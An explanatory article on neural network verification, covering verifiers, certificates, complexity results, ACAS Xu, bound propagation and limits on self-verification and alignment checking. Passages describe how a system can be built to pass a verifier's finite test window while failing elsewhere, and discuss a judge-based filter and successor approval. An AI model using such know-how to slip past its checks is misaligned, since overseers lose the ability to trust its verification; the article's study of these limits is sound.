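# Certifying neural networks by bounded checks, and the limits of self-verification

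## What is checked, by what, and what counts as self-verification

Neural network verification is a field of computer science that tries to prove statements about what a trained neural network does over a whole range of inputs, whereas testing runs the network on examples. The field began with networks that control autonomous systems and later expanded to image classifiers and other networks (Cordeiro, Daggitt and colleagues, *Neural Network Verification is a Programming Language Challenge*, 2025). Its results matter most to people who must approve a network for use in, say, an aircraft, and to people who must judge someone else's approval. A related and older problem arises when a system is used to verify itself.

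### A network as a finite list of numbers

A neural network is a function from lists of numbers to lists of numbers. *Floating-Point Neural Network Verification at the Software Level* (Manino, Farias and colleagues, 2025) defines it as a composition of simpler functions, called layers. In a feedforward ReLU network, each layer multiplies the list of numbers from the previous layer by a table of weights, adds a list of biases, and applies ReLU(s) = max(0, s) to each result, which replaces negative numbers with zero. The last layer usually omits ReLU. "Feedforward" means that no value loops back to an earlier layer. Training sets the weights and biases, which do not change afterwards. The trained network is therefore a finite list of numbers and a fixed sequence of multiplications, additions and comparisons with zero.

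A network small enough to work through by hand is

y = ReLU(x1 + x2) + ReLU(x1 − x2).

The network has two inputs, two ReLUs and one output. Its nine parameters are six weights, each 1 or −1, and three biases, all zero. When x1 = 0.5 and x2 = 0.8, the first ReLU has input 1.3 and outputs 1.3, while the second has input −0.3 and outputs 0. The network's output y is therefore 1.3.

A property is a statement that every input in a given set leads to an output in a given set. An example is the claim that y never exceeds 2.5 when both inputs lie between −1 and 1. Here the input set is a square and the output set is all numbers up to 2.5. A single counterexample, meaning an input in the square for which y is above 2.5, is enough to refute the claim. Practical properties have the same form. Cordeiro and colleagues give the example of ACAS Xu, a set of test problems built around an aircraft collision-avoidance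 network with five input measurements and five possible pieces of advice. One of its properties requires that the network never output "clear of conflict" when another aircraft is directly ahead and closing in.

The obvious first step is to try some inputs. A grid with a spacing of 0.01 in each direction puts 40,401 points in the square, and the largest y on it is 2, comfortably under the limit. That is decent evidence, but it proves nothing about the points in between. To see why, add one more term to the network:

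500 × [ReLU(x1 − 0.501) − 2 ReLU(x1 − 0.505) + ReLU(x1 − 0.509)].

The term is zero except for x1 between 0.501 and 0.509, where it forms a spike of height 2. No grid point falls inside that strip, so the original and altered networks agree at all 40,401 points. But at x1 = 0.505, x2 = 0, the altered network outputs 3.01. Random points do somewhat better than the grid, but the violating region covers only about 1/800 of the square, so a thousand random points would still miss it more than a quarter of the time. A narrower spike would be harder to hit, and three ReLUs are enough to make one arbitrarily narrow.

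Trying every input is also impractical. The 32-bit number format common in machine learning has about two billion values between −1 and 1, so this toy network's two inputs have more than four billion billion possible combinations. Checking them all at a billion evaluations per second would take over a century, and each additional input would multiply that time by about two billion.

### Verifiers, certificates and the trusted base

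A verifier is a program that tries to prove a property of a network or find a counterexample. It may also return "unknown". A verifier is sound if it never declares a false property proved, so a program that always returned "unknown" would be sound but useless. A verifier is complete if, given enough time, it always reaches a correct yes or no. Definitions of completeness vary, so it helps to check which one a tool's documentation uses. *No Soundness in the Real World* (2025) requires only that a complete algorithm predict every true property to be true, which a program could do by declaring everything proved.

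An algorithm can be proved sound, but the program that implements it can still have bugs. The field's annual competition gives some idea of how often this matters. Ladner, Kaulen and colleagues (2026), in *The 7th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2026)*, report on thirteen tools, eight of which had at least one incorrect result or missing counterexample. Agate, an early work in progress, had 955. NeuralSAT, which came fourth, had 94, and the winner, α,β-CROWN, had one against 3,164 solved problems. Because the count includes counterexamples that a tool failed to submit, it overstates unsoundness. But the competition can also miss unsound results, because the organisers generally do not know the right answers beforehand. When tools disagree, the burden of proof falls on whichever tool reports a counterexample, so a false "proved" tends to be discovered only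 if another tool finds an input that refutes it.

A user who cannot inspect a verifier's code can ask for a certificate along with the verdict. A certificate is a record of a proof that a separate and usually much simpler program, the checker, can accept or reject without repeating the search. *BlockCert* (2025) traces its version of the idea to proof-carrying code, in which software arrives with a proof that it obeys a safety policy. The receiving computer checks the proof before running the software, so the receiver need not trust whoever wrote it. For ReLU networks, Gokavarapu's *Proof-Carrying PWL Verification for ReLU Networks* (2025) describes certificates made of fractions and a basic ten-line checking routine that works in exact arithmetic. The verifier can therefore use fast, inexact arithmetic and does not have to be trusted. Competition practice lags behind this work, and Ladner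 and colleagues list proofs that no counterexample exists as a longer-term goal for entrants.

The user still has to trust the trusted base, which is everything that must be correct for an accepted certificate to establish its claim. *ProofSketcher* (2026), a system that pairs a language model with a proof checker, is designed to keep this base minimal by having a small trusted checker examine every certificate that its solvers return. For the claim y ≤ 2.5, the base would include the checker, the machine that runs it, and the assumptions that the nine numbers in the file are the nine numbers in the deployed network and that the network's actual arithmetic behaves like the arithmetic in the proof. It would not include the verifier, because a sound checker will reject a bad certificate, so the worst a faulty verifier can do is fail to produce a good one.

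### Why checking can be easier than finding

All of this is useful only if checking a proof takes less work than finding it, and often it does. Solving a hard sudoku can take an hour, but checking a filled-in grid only requires confirming that each of the nine rows, nine columns and nine boxes contains every digit once, and that the grid matches the printed clues.

The gap between finding an answer and checking it is wider in factorisation. RSA-896 is a 270-digit number from a list of public challenges, the product of two primes that its makers kept secret. On 19 September 2026 Stephen Weis factored it with the help of Claude, Anthropic's AI model, and published both 135-digit factors in *RSA-896* (2026). *Can AI Crack RSA Encryption?* (Eisele, 2026) reports that the search took ten days and about 30 years of graphics-processor time. Anyone can confirm the result with one multiplication.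 Earlier that month the engineer Eric Lu had posted a factor of a smaller challenge number, RSA-260, with almost no explanation of how he found it beyond a probably joking reference to pencil and paper. A single division was still enough to confirm the factor, as Scientific American's *Was this record-setting encryption crack a fluke—or the new normal?* pointed out, so Lu's method, honesty and computer were all outside the trusted base.

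The P versus NP question is, roughly, whether every problem whose solutions can be checked quickly can also be solved quickly. Most people who work on it expect the answer to be no. Lance Fortnow, a complexity theorist who agrees, wrote in Computational Complexity's *Uneasy Lies the Head that Wears the Crown* (2026) that he expects no proof in his lifetime, from a person or a machine.

For neural networks, the gap between finding evidence and checking it depends heavily on whether the property is true or false. If it is false, a single input is enough to show this, and the checker runs the network once on that input and looks at the output. *Iterated Narrow Networks* (2026) uses this procedure, with an input that takes few digits to write down, to show that searching for such an input is in NP. The search is also among the hardest problems in NP, even for networks only four units wide. If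 the property is true, a proof has to account for the entire input set, and the natural way to do that is by cases, according to which ReLUs pass their input on and which output zero. Two ReLUs give four cases, and three hundred give more cases than there are atoms in the observable universe, although many of them may be impossible and a good argument can handle many at once.

A proof that no solution exists can be far larger than the evidence that one does, as a problem from pure mathematics shows. A Pythagorean triple is three whole numbers with a² + b² = c², such as 3, 4 and 5. *Solving and Verifying the boolean Pythagorean Triples problem via Cube-and-Conquer* (Heule, Kullmann and Marek, 2016) examines whether the numbers from 1 to n can be split into two groups so that neither contains a complete triple. This is possible for n up to 7,824, and the evidence is a list of which group each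 number goes in, which takes up less than a kilobyte and can be checked by a computer in a second. It becomes impossible at 7,825, and the proof took 800 processor cores about two days to find and ran to almost 200 terabytes, though a far shorter proof might exist. Network verifiers have the same problem on a smaller scale. *Proof Minimization in Neural Network Verification* (2025) describes verifiers that store many intermediate results, some of which the final proof never uses, and treats proof size as a limit on where such verifiers are practical.

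So a certifier should expect checking a refutation to take little computation, and should estimate the certificate's size before commissioning a proof. For y ≤ 2.5, the certificate is very small.

### Theories, proofs and consistency

The limits on self-verification depend on exactly what "proof" means. *Verifier Theory and Unverifiability* (Yampolskiy, 2016) lists the parts of a formal theory: an alphabet of symbols, a grammar for combining them into statements, axioms accepted without proof, and rules for deriving new statements from old ones. Peano arithmetic, the standard theory of the whole numbers, is an example. A proof in a formal theory is a finite list of statements, each of which is an axiom or follows from earlier statements by one of the rules. A machine can check each line without any insight into why the proof works.

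A theory is consistent if it proves no contradiction, such as 0 = 1. Under the usual rules of logic, an inconsistent theory proves every statement it can express, so its proofs establish nothing. Since proofs are strings of symbols, and numbers can encode strings, arithmetic can express the claim that a given theory contains no proof of 0 = 1, which is called the theory's consistency statement. A bounded version covers only proofs up to a given length. There are finitely many of these, so a computer could in principle check them all, though this would take far too long for any interesting length. The unbounded statement covers infinitely many possible proofs, and Kurt Gödel showed in 1931 that no consistent theory with enough arithmetic can prove its own consistency statement.

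Gödel's theorem applies to formal theories, which have axioms and rules of inference. A neural network has neither. It turns lists of numbers into other lists of numbers, and an output such as 1.3 is neither a theorem nor a contradiction, so the network cannot be consistent or inconsistent. The theorem therefore does not show that a network cannot verify itself, though Yampolskiy comes close to that conclusion when he writes that self-verifying agents in general are subject to it. The claim that y stays below 2.5 is a statement about the network, and a formal theory can prove it in a few lines.

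A language model that prints mathematical sentences looks more like a theory, but only superficially. Its sentences need not follow from one another, and it may print a statement on one occasion and its negation on the next. Gödel's theorem becomes relevant when a system acts on proofs in a definite theory and the question is whether that same theory can prove them trustworthy.

### Three meanings of self-verification

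People use "self-verification" for at least three activities, and results about one of them often turn up as arguments about another.

A reasoner may try to prove that its own rules of reasoning are trustworthy. Formally, this means proving within a theory that the theory is consistent or, more ambitiously, that whatever it proves is true. Gödel's theorem and a related result by Martin Löb, on when a theory can prove that its own proofs are reliable, bear on which of these statements can be proved at all. Even a successful proof would give an outsider little assurance, because an inconsistent theory proves everything, including its own consistency.

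Checking one's own outputs is a much more ordinary task, and no theorem rules it out. A program can factor a number, for example, and then multiply the factors to check the result. Such a check is useful if it catches the mistakes the system actually makes. Multiplication is a good check on factoring because it is simple and has nothing in common with the search for factors. If the same network writes an answer and then grades it, a gap in its training may cause the same error in both steps. Yampolskiy notes that a self-verifier could contain an error that makes it wrongly confirm its own correctness. In the crudest case, a program prints "correct" for every input, including its own code. The problem largely disappears when a system can attach a certificate to its output, because someone else can then run the checker.

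Approving a successor is different because the system being checked is new. Suppose further training changes one weight in the example network, so that the first term becomes ReLU(1.6 x1 + x2). With both inputs at 1, the output is now 2.6. The old proof is still correct, but it applies to a network that is no longer in use. For a fixed property like this one, the remedy is to verify the new network from scratch. Yampolskiy would ideally have every generation of a self-improving system produce a proof of its safety that outsiders can examine. If outsiders do examine it, the approval no longer depends on the system's word.

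The hard case is a successor that will itself reason and approve its own successors. The predecessor cannot list everything the successor will do, so it has to rely on how the successor reasons. If both reason in the same theory, the predecessor is again vouching for its own rules. The questions are then what the predecessor must prove before handing over, and whether the assurance still holds after a hundred handovers.

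## Choosing a property that a finite check can settle

Before asking whether a system may approve its successor, we need to state a property of one network that a computer can settle in finite time. Whether that is possible depends on which inputs the property covers, what arithmetic the network uses, how many times it runs, and whether the claim concerns one network or every possible one. The claim that y never exceeds 2.5 is easy to check because it covers a bounded square of inputs and concerns a single run of one network, which uses simple arithmetic and is defined by nine known numbers. Other choices can make the check too long to complete, and a few leave no algorithm that is sure to finish.

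### Listing every input

The simplest finite check runs the network on every input it could receive. For a function of one 32-bit number, that means about 4.3 billion runs, which take a computer seconds or minutes. Manino and colleagues checked the building blocks of neural network code this way, including SoftSign, x / (1 + |x|), which some networks use in place of ReLU. In exact arithmetic, SoftSign never decreases as x grows, but in 32-bit arithmetic it falls from 0.9375 at x = 15 to about 0.93749994 at an x three millionths larger. Of 57 such claims about common functions, 44 are true of the 32-bit versions.

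This method is already impractical with two inputs, since it would take an estimated century or more on the toy network. One remedy is to change the network so that it has fewer possible inputs. Suppose the toy network first rounds x1 and x2 to the nearest 0.01. The 40,401 grid points, which were only a sample before, are now the only values that reach the ReLUs, so running the network on all of them is a proof. The weights still produce the spike between 0.501 and 0.509, but no rounded input falls in that range.

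### The ACAS Xu networks

ACAS Xu is the uncrewed-aircraft version of a collision-avoidance system that was still in development when most of this research began. Its designers calculated in advance how good each possible advisory would be in each situation and stored the scores in a table. The table took up two gigabytes, too much for flight hardware, so they trained neural networks to approximate it in 2.4 megabytes. According to *Verifying Quantized Neural Networks using SMT-Based Model Checking* (2021), they split the table by two of its seven inputs, using nine intervals for the time until the aircraft lose vertical separation and five possible previous advisories, which resulted in 45 networks. Each network takes the other five inputs: the distance to the other aircraft, the angle to it, its heading, and the speeds of both aircraft.

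Each network has 300 ReLU neurons in six layers. The standard test set has ten properties, four applied to all 45 networks and six to one network each, for a total of 186 problems (Kaulen, Ladner and colleagues, 2025, *The 6th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2025)*). When researchers first tried these problems, running times ranged from seconds to days, and some runs never finished.

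Jia and Rinard (2021), in *Verifying Low-dimensional Input Neural Networks via Input Quantization*, got around most of this difficulty by rounding. They put a layer in front of the network that moves each input to the nearest value in the original table. The table has 32 distances, 41 angles, 41 headings and four values for each speed, so the network can receive only

32 × 41 × 41 × 4 × 4 = 860,672

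different inputs. Running a network with seven hidden layers of 100 neurons on all of them took 0.87 seconds. That is enough to settle every property of the form "inputs like this lead to outputs like that", because the results can be stored and searched. They also timed one property separately. It requires a "strong left" advisory when another aircraft is close, even if the previous advisory was "weak right". Only 60 of the rounded inputs meet its conditions, and checking them took two thousandths of a second, against 171 seconds for ReluVal, a verifier of the time that analyses the network's internal calculations.

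The comparison slightly favors enumeration, because ReluVal's result covers every input in a continuous region, while the enumeration covers only a network that rounds its inputs first, so the aircraft must also run the rounding layer. An input just inside the region that a property covers may round to a grid point just outside it, so Jia and Rinard check every point to which an input in the region can round. Rounding also means that slightly different situations get identical advice. Jia and Rinard consider this acceptable because, in earlier simulations, looking up the nearest table entry avoided collisions effectively. They trained their own networks because the original training data was not public, so their timings are not for the original 45 networks.

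Enumeration needs very little theory. It works for any kind of network that runs quickly, and if the certifier runs the network on the deployed hardware and software, the result already accounts for rounding errors.

### Why listing fails for images

Identifying one of the 860,672 inputs takes just under 20 bits. A picture from CIFAR-10, a standard collection of small colour images, consists of 32 × 32 × 3 = 3,072 numbers, each with 256 possible values, so there are 256^3,072 possible pictures, or about 10^7,398.

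A guarantee need not cover every possible picture, since most look like static. The usual property is local robustness, which means that the network gives the same answer for every slightly altered version of one picture. If each of the picture's 3,072 numbers may move up or down by at most two levels, each has five possible values (fewer if it starts near black or full brightness). There are then up to 5^3,072 altered pictures, or about 10^2,147. A computer that tried a billion a second for a year would get through about 3 × 10^16, enough to try every combination of values for 23 of the numbers with the rest unchanged. Even if coarser rounding left only two levels per number, there would still be about 10^925 pictures.

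### Why a clever method can still be slow

A verifier for images therefore has to check many inputs at once, which ReLU networks make possible. Once the verifier fixes which ReLUs pass their input on and which output zero, the network reduces to one linear formula. Linear programming, a standard technique for systems of linear inequalities, can then settle the property for every input with that on–off pattern. The toy network has four patterns, with y equal to 2x1, x1 + x2, x1 − x2 or 0, and none of these exceeds 2 on the square. So a finite check can cover infinitely many real inputs. However, n ReLUs can have up to 2^n patterns. Branch and bound usually avoids checking them all, but no known method avoids exponential growth on every network.

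There is a good reason to expect that none will. It comes from 3-SAT, a logic puzzle in which each clause joins three variables, or their negations, with "or". The task is to find true-or-false values that make every clause true. 3-SAT is among the hardest problems in NP, and it fits inside a ReLU network. Take the clause

A or (not B) or C,

and write 1 for true and 0 for false. "Not B" then has the value 1 − b, and the clause is false only when a, 1 − b and c are all zero. The unit

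ReLU(1 − a − (1 − b) − c) = ReLU(b − a − c)

therefore outputs 1 when a = 0, b = 1 and c = 0, and outputs 0 for the other seven combinations. Build one such unit per clause, and let the first output of the network, y1, be 1 minus their sum. For inputs of 0 and 1, y1 equals 1 exactly when every clause is true.

Verifiers usually accept boxes of inputs, and a box from 0 to 1 also contains fractions. If every variable is ½, the unit for any clause with three different variables computes ReLU(−½) = 0, so the clause counts as true, even if the puzzle has no solution. To rule out fractions, the network also computes x − ReLU(2x − 1) for each variable x. This term rises from 0 to ½ as x goes from 0 to ½, then falls back to 0 at x = 1, so it is zero only at the two ends. The second output, y2, is the sum of these terms. The puzzle has a solution exactly when some input in the box gives y1 = 1 and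 y2 = 0.

A fast, complete verifier could quickly decide whether any input gives those outputs, which would solve 3-SAT and, through it, every other problem in NP. This is what it means for verification to be NP-hard. An earlier version of the argument had a flaw. Manino and colleagues found that every number between 0 and 1 passes that version's test for fractions. Alsmann, Lange and Sälzer (2026), in *The Complexity of Verifying Feedforward Neural Networks in Quantised Settings*, likewise write that researchers claimed the result in 2017 and others proved it in 2021.

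The annual competition tests verifiers with this construction under the name SAT ReLU. This benchmark has 100 puzzles with up to 100 variables, and half of the puzzles have a solution. The organisers know the right answers beforehand, unlike for most competition problems, so a wrong verdict exposes a bug. To guarantee that a puzzle in their own collection has no solution, Manino and colleagues start from the contradiction "x and not x" and repeatedly replace a clause with two longer ones, one containing a new variable and the other its negation.

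*Random Parameter Noise Does Not Make Exact ReLU Verification Easy* (2026) responds to roughly the objection that these networks have hand-picked weights and that the disorder of real training would destroy the constructions. It starts from a form of 3-SAT in which either some assignment satisfies every clause or every assignment violates at least a tenth of them, and it uses four ReLUs per clause. Even so, worst-case hardness is a poor guide to how hard any particular network is to verify. Ladner and colleagues report 60,000 robustness checks on image classifiers trained to be robust. The verifier α,β-CROWN reached its limit of 1,000 seconds per check on 2,994 of them. The timeout rate ranged from about 1% for the easiest classifier to 14% for the hardest, so a certifier learns more about a particular network from a trial run than from the theorem.

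### Fewer bits, fewer inputs, other architectures

Finite precision does not make verifying real networks easier in the worst case, even though it limits each number to finitely many values. Alsmann and colleagues show that verifying feedforward ReLU networks at a fixed precision is still NP-complete, whether the property consists of linear inequalities or conditions on individual bits.

The earlier *Scalable Verification of Quantized Neural Networks (Technical Report)* (2020) showed that verifying such networks against bit-level conditions is PSPACE-hard, which looked worse. PSPACE contains every problem that a computer can solve with a moderate amount of memory and no limit on time, and most researchers believe it is larger than NP. Alsmann and colleagues attribute the extra difficulty to the bit-level conditions and reject the common reading that low precision itself causes it. But their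 own results show that verifying bit-level properties at fixed precision is only NP-complete, so the extra difficulty also seems to require a bit-width that is part of the input. A short problem statement could then call for enormously long numbers. This can't happen when certifying an 8-bit network for a known chip, because the bit-width is fixed.

A network with few inputs can still be hard to check, because one number can encode many true-or-false choices in its digits. *Fractal Gadgets for Neural Networks* (2026) turns any 3-SAT puzzle into a ReLU network with one input and at most three units in each layer. The input is written in base 4, with 1 for true and 3 for false, and successive layers remove one digit at a time and test it against the clauses. The result assumes that the input is one of these encoded numbers, which form a scattered set of points instead of an interval. *Iterated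 Narrow Networks* gives a hardness result for an ordinary box of inputs and networks four units wide, but it uses four inputs. Some questions do become easy with one input. *Parameterized Hardness of Zonotope Containment and Neural Network Verification* (2025) shows that a computer can determine in polynomial time (time that grows no faster than a fixed power of the problem's size) whether a one-input ReLU network's outputs cover every real number. Jia and Rinard's method worked because each of the five ACAS Xu inputs had few possible values, and it would have failed at full precision.

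Transformers, the networks behind language models, are less well understood. They combine parts of their input using softmax, a function built from exponentials, so they do not break up into linear pieces, and the argument from on–off patterns does not apply. *Iterated Narrow Networks* shows that an approximate version of the question is NP-complete for networks with six units per layer and smooth functions such as tanh and the sigmoid. In this version, either some output comes within a distance δ of the target region or every output stays more than 2δ away, and the verifier must decide which. The paper leaves softmax and attention as an open problem. For exact arithmetic with smooth functions, whether an algorithm exists at all depends on contested hypotheses.

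A property of a single transformer run can still be settled by a finite check in principle, if precision is finite and prompt length is limited. But a vocabulary of 50,000 tokens gives about 10^470 prompts of 100 tokens. In the competition that Kaulen and colleagues describe, the test set for transformers that classify images has two small networks, with two or three layers and about 70,000 parameters each. Two other test sets include larger networks with transformer parts, but these networks have only four or five inputs.

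### Running the network again and again

A collision-avoidance network runs repeatedly, and its advice changes the aircraft's course, which changes the next input. A network could therefore satisfy all ten of the standard properties and still guide two aircraft into each other over a minute. *Neural Network Compression of ACAS Xu Early Prototype is Unsafe* (2022) examines this loop. It rounds the positions and speeds of the aircraft, whereas Jia and Rinard rounded only the network's inputs, and works backwards from collisions to the situations that lead to them. It concludes that the compression is unsafe. Until recently, competition entrants could not state properties of this loop directly. According to Ladner and colleagues, the format introduced in 2026 is the competition's first that can express several applications of one network.

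*Iterated Narrow Networks*, by Bournez, Cohen and Wurm, shows how much repetition can cost. It considers a ReLU network with four inputs, four outputs and at most four units per layer, whose outputs become its next inputs. The weights are fractions and the arithmetic is exact. The question is whether any starting point in one box ever leads to a point in another box, and the answer depends on the limit on the number of runs:

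| Limit on the number of runs | Difficulty |
|---|---|
| Written as tally marks, so that 1,000 runs need 1,000 marks | NP-complete |
| Written as an ordinary number, so that ten digits can mean billions of runs | NEXP-complete: even checking a proposed solution can take exponential time |
| None | Undecidable: no algorithm answers correctly in every case |

The proof makes the network imitate a Turing machine, an abstract computer that reads and writes symbols on an unlimited tape and can carry out any computation. Two of the four numbers hold the tape on either side of the machine's current position, again as base-4 digits of 1 and 3. One of these also holds the machine's internal state. The third number is working space. The fourth starts at zero and rises permanently if the network reads an invalid digit, so starting points that don't encode a tape cannot produce a false success. Reaching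 the target box then means the machine has stopped, and Alan Turing proved that no algorithm can decide in general whether a program stops.

The undecidable case depends on exact arithmetic, because the tape requires numbers with unlimited digits. On real hardware, four 32-bit numbers have 2^128 combinations, or about 3 × 10^38, so the sequence must eventually repeat and the check is finite. That is still too many combinations to check in practice, so a limit of ten or twenty runs is much more useful to a certifier. The construction also magnifies small differences fourfold at every shift of the tape. Bournez and colleagues believe, but have not proved, that networks that never magnify differences avoid the two hardest cases.

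### Claims about every program

The most general limit on verification, Rice's theorem (1953), also follows from Turing's result. If a property depends only on what a program computes, not on how its code is written, and some programs have it while others don't, then no algorithm can decide for every program whether it has that property. For example, take the property "always gives a safe answer". Given any program M and an input for it, we can write a new program that runs M on that input and, once M stops, gives a safe answer. If M never stops, the new program never answers. An algorithm that could decide whether the new program has the property would therefore decide whether M stops, which Turing's result rules out.

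A finite structure is a finite collection of objects with relations between them, such as a set of cities and the roads that connect them. A computer can check a sentence like "every city has a road leading out of it" on any one map by going through the cities. But Trakhtenbrot's theorem, from 1950, shows that no algorithm can list exactly the sentences that are true of every finite structure, provided that the language has at least one relation between pairs of objects. The proof again uses halting, since a sentence can describe a complete run of a Turing machine, and a finite structure can satisfy that sentence only if the run ends.

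In *On the Undecidability of Artificial Intelligence Alignment*, Melo, Máximo and colleagues (2024) define an AI system as aligned if each of its outputs passes a "judge", a program that takes an input and an output and returns true or false. By Rice's theorem, no algorithm can decide this for an arbitrary system, so they would allow only systems whose design guarantees that they halt. A feedforward network always halts, and if its inputs are L bits long, running it on all 2^L inputs and judging each output determines whether it is aligned. Melo and colleagues call this decidable but intractable. A loop can remove the guarantee of halting, for example when someone turns a language model into an agent by calling it repeatedly, so they suggest a counter that forces the whole system to stop. They also propose an alternative that requires less computation, a filter that runs the judge on each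 output and replaces any it rejects with a default answer that it accepts.

Gumbau Mezquita (2026), in *The Unverifiability of Artificial General Intelligence (AGI) Alignment, Static and Dynamic*, answers that halting does not remove the problem. He agrees that exhaustive search can decide a property of one fixed finite system. But he argues that a general AI needs a guarantee across all finite hardware configurations, because a system that rewrites itself might end up in any of them. By Trakhtenbrot's theorem, no algorithm can decide in general whether such a guarantee holds.

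A program can halt on every input and still have properties that no algorithm can decide. For example, suppose a program takes a whole number n and returns 1 if a given machine M stops within n steps, and 0 otherwise. It always halts, but deciding whether it ever returns 1 is the halting problem. Melo and colleagues' enumeration works because the inputs also have a fixed length. Their filter is only as good as its judge, which they acknowledge is the hard part to write. The filter also checks one output at a time, so it can miss harm that builds up over many acceptable steps.

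Gumbau Mezquita's reply does not affect the ordinary certifier's problem. An aviation authority approves one network, or 45, on hardware with a known amount of memory. Even a guarantee over every configuration up to a fixed size covers finitely many cases. Undecidability arises only when the size has no limit, and even then some guarantees can be proved. Trakhtenbrot's theorem rules out a single procedure that decides every sentence, but many individual sentences about all finite systems have short proofs. The filter is an example, since its outputs pass the judge for any halting model behind it, however large the model.

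### The trilemma

Gumbau Mezquita derives a trilemma from these results: no verification method for such systems can be sound, complete and tractable at once, where tractable means that it always finishes in polynomial time. For systems that rewrite their own code, he assumes that properties are stated in a logic that can express any PSPACE problem. He concludes that some of these properties have "no sub-exponential verification procedure", assuming that P, the class of problems that a computer can solve in polynomial time, is not equal to PSPACE.

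If P ≠ PSPACE, the hardest PSPACE problems have no polynomial-time procedure, but they don't necessarily require exponential time. A procedure that takes 2^√n steps on a problem of size n is slower than any polynomial-time procedure for large n, but still far faster than one that takes 2^n. At n = 10,000, the first needs about 10^30 steps and the second about 10^3,010. Ruling out all such intermediate running times would take a stronger assumption.

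The trilemma still holds, because it needs only the weaker conclusion. For feedforward ReLU networks it does not even depend on PSPACE, since the 3-SAT construction gives the same result if P ≠ NP. But it concerns the worst case over problems of every size. Current verifiers deal with it by giving up completeness within a time limit. They return "unknown" or run out of time on some problems and settle the rest.

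### Verifiers that examine only some behaviour

Another of Gumbau Mezquita's theorems applies directly to testing. It concerns a verifier that, at each stage of a system's development, judges the system only by its behaviour on a finite set of inputs, called the window. He assumes that the verifier is "faithful", meaning that it approves any system whose behaviour in the window is entirely correct. For every such verifier, there is a sequence of systems that it approves at every stage, although each one violates the property.

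The proof relies on the windows following a computable rule. Someone who knows the rule can build a system that gives correct answers inside the current window and wrong ones everywhere else. Some inputs always lie outside the window, because the window is finite and the set of possible inputs is infinite. The toy network's spike works the same way, with a grid of 40,401 points as the window.

The construction needs a possible input outside the window to carry the fault. If the possible inputs are finite in number, the window can include them all, as in Jia and Rinard's enumeration, and the construction fails. The developer must also know the window when building the faulty system. If a tester picks inputs at random after the developer has handed over the system, the exact construction no longer works, though random tests will usually miss a small enough fault.

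The assumption that the verdict depends only on behaviour in the window excludes most of the tools in this field. Gumbau Mezquita argues that any verifier that finishes in finite time must be restricted in this way because it cannot inspect infinitely many behaviours. But a verifier can reason about infinitely many inputs without running the network on any of them. The formula for ReLU(x) is enough to prove that it is never negative. Similarly, the four linear formulas for the toy network cover every point in the square, including points that would never be tested.

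Adding the spike changes the weights but none of the outputs on the grid. A sound verifier that reads the weights must account for the three new ReLUs, and it cannot prove that y stays below 2.5, because that is no longer true. A complete verifier will eventually find a counterexample such as x1 = 0.505, x2 = 0. Rice's theorem still prevents any verifier from doing this for all programs, but a feedforward ReLU network has finitely many on–off patterns, and checking each one is a linear problem. The finite-window theorem does apply to anyone who can only send inputs and see outputs, which is the usual position of an outside tester without access to the weights.

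## Bounding a network's outputs and splitting into cases

A network with hundreds of ReLUs has too many on–off patterns to list, so the leading verifiers start with bound propagation, which computes rough limits that hold for every input at once. They then use branch and bound, which splits the problem into cases only where those limits are too loose to settle the property. Checking the claim that y never exceeds 2.5 when x1 and x2 lie between −1 and 1 takes about a page of arithmetic with this method.

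### Intervals

Write z1 = x1 + x2 and z2 = x1 − x2 for the inputs to the two ReLUs, so that y = ReLU(z1) + ReLU(z2). Interval arithmetic carries a lowest and a highest possible value through each step:

- x1 and x2 each lie between −1 and 1.
- z1 and z2 therefore each lie between −2 and 2.
- ReLU(z1) and ReLU(z2) each lie between 0 and 2.
- y lies between 0 and 4.

So y ≤ 4, which is true but too weak. Interval arithmetic adds the maxima of z1 and z2, which cannot occur together, because z1 reaches 2 only when x1 = x2 = 1 and z2 reaches 2 only when x1 = 1 and x2 = −1. The method misses this because it does not track the inputs that z1 and z2 share. In a deep network this happens at every layer, and the errors build up.

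These limits are loose, but no output can fall outside them. For the altered network, whose narrow spike the check of 40,401 grid points missed, the same arithmetic gives y ≤ 499. This limit is correct but useless, and no verifier could mistake it for a proof that y stays below 2.5.

### Straight lines in place of ReLUs

Linear bound propagation keeps track of shared inputs by expressing every limit as a linear formula. The only obstacle is the bend in ReLU. Suppose z lies between l and u, where l is negative and u is positive. A straight line from height 0 at z = l to height u at z = u stays on or above ReLU over that range:

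ReLU(z) ≤ u(z − l)/(u − l).

Here l = −2 and u = 2 for both ReLUs, so the line is (z + 2)/2, and

y ≤ (z1 + 2)/2 + (z2 + 2)/2 = (z1 + z2)/2 + 2 = x1 + 2 ≤ 3.

The x2 terms cancel, which interval arithmetic could not detect. But the upper limit of 3 is still above 2.5, because the lines overestimate the ReLU outputs. At x1 = 1, x2 = 0, for example, both ReLUs receive 1 and output 1, while the lines allow 1.5 each. A verifier that stopped here would have to return "unknown", since the true maximum could be 2, which is below 2.5, or 2.9, which is above it. Bound propagation is therefore sound but incomplete.

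CROWN, a method from 2018, does the same for deeper networks by working backwards. It starts with the output as a weighted sum of the last layer's ReLUs. To get an upper limit, it replaces each ReLU that has a positive weight with a line above it, and each one that has a negative weight with a line below it. It then substitutes the formula for those ReLUs' inputs in terms of the layer before, and repeats until only the network's own inputs remain. The largest value of the resulting formula on a box is easy to find, because each input simply goes to one end of its range. If the formula is a·x + c and the box has centre x̂ and half-widths ε, the maximum is

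a·x̂ + |a|·ε + c.

For x1 + 2 on the square, this gives 0 + 1 + 2 = 3.

Each line requires values for l and u, so CROWN first runs the same calculation for every ReLU in the earlier layers. If l is at least zero or u is at most zero, the ReLU is stable, meaning its input keeps the same sign over the whole input set. A stable ReLU is already a straight line over that set, so it adds no error. All the error comes from unstable ReLUs, and their number often matters more than the size of the network.

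### Splitting on the sign of a ReLU's input

A verifier can remove an unstable ReLU by treating its two signs separately. Start with z1.

**Case 1: x1 + x2 ≤ 0.** The first ReLU outputs 0, so y = ReLU(z2), which is at most 2.

**Case 2: x1 + x2 ≥ 0.** The first ReLU passes its input on, so y = x1 + x2 + ReLU(z2). Replacing the second ReLU with its line gives

y ≤ x1 + x2 + (x1 − x2 + 2)/2 = 1.5 x1 + 0.5 x2 + 1 ≤ 3.

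That is not enough, so this case needs another split, on the sign of z2.

**Case 2a: x1 + x2 ≥ 0 and x1 − x2 ≤ 0.** The second ReLU outputs 0, so y = x1 + x2 ≤ 2.

**Case 2b: x1 + x2 ≥ 0 and x1 − x2 ≥ 0.** Both ReLUs output their inputs unchanged, so y = (x1 + x2) + (x1 − x2) = 2x1 ≤ 2.

Every point of the square belongs to case 1, 2a or 2b, so y never exceeds 2 and the claim is true. The proof has three final cases, one fewer than listing patterns would have required, because case 1 did not need a second split.

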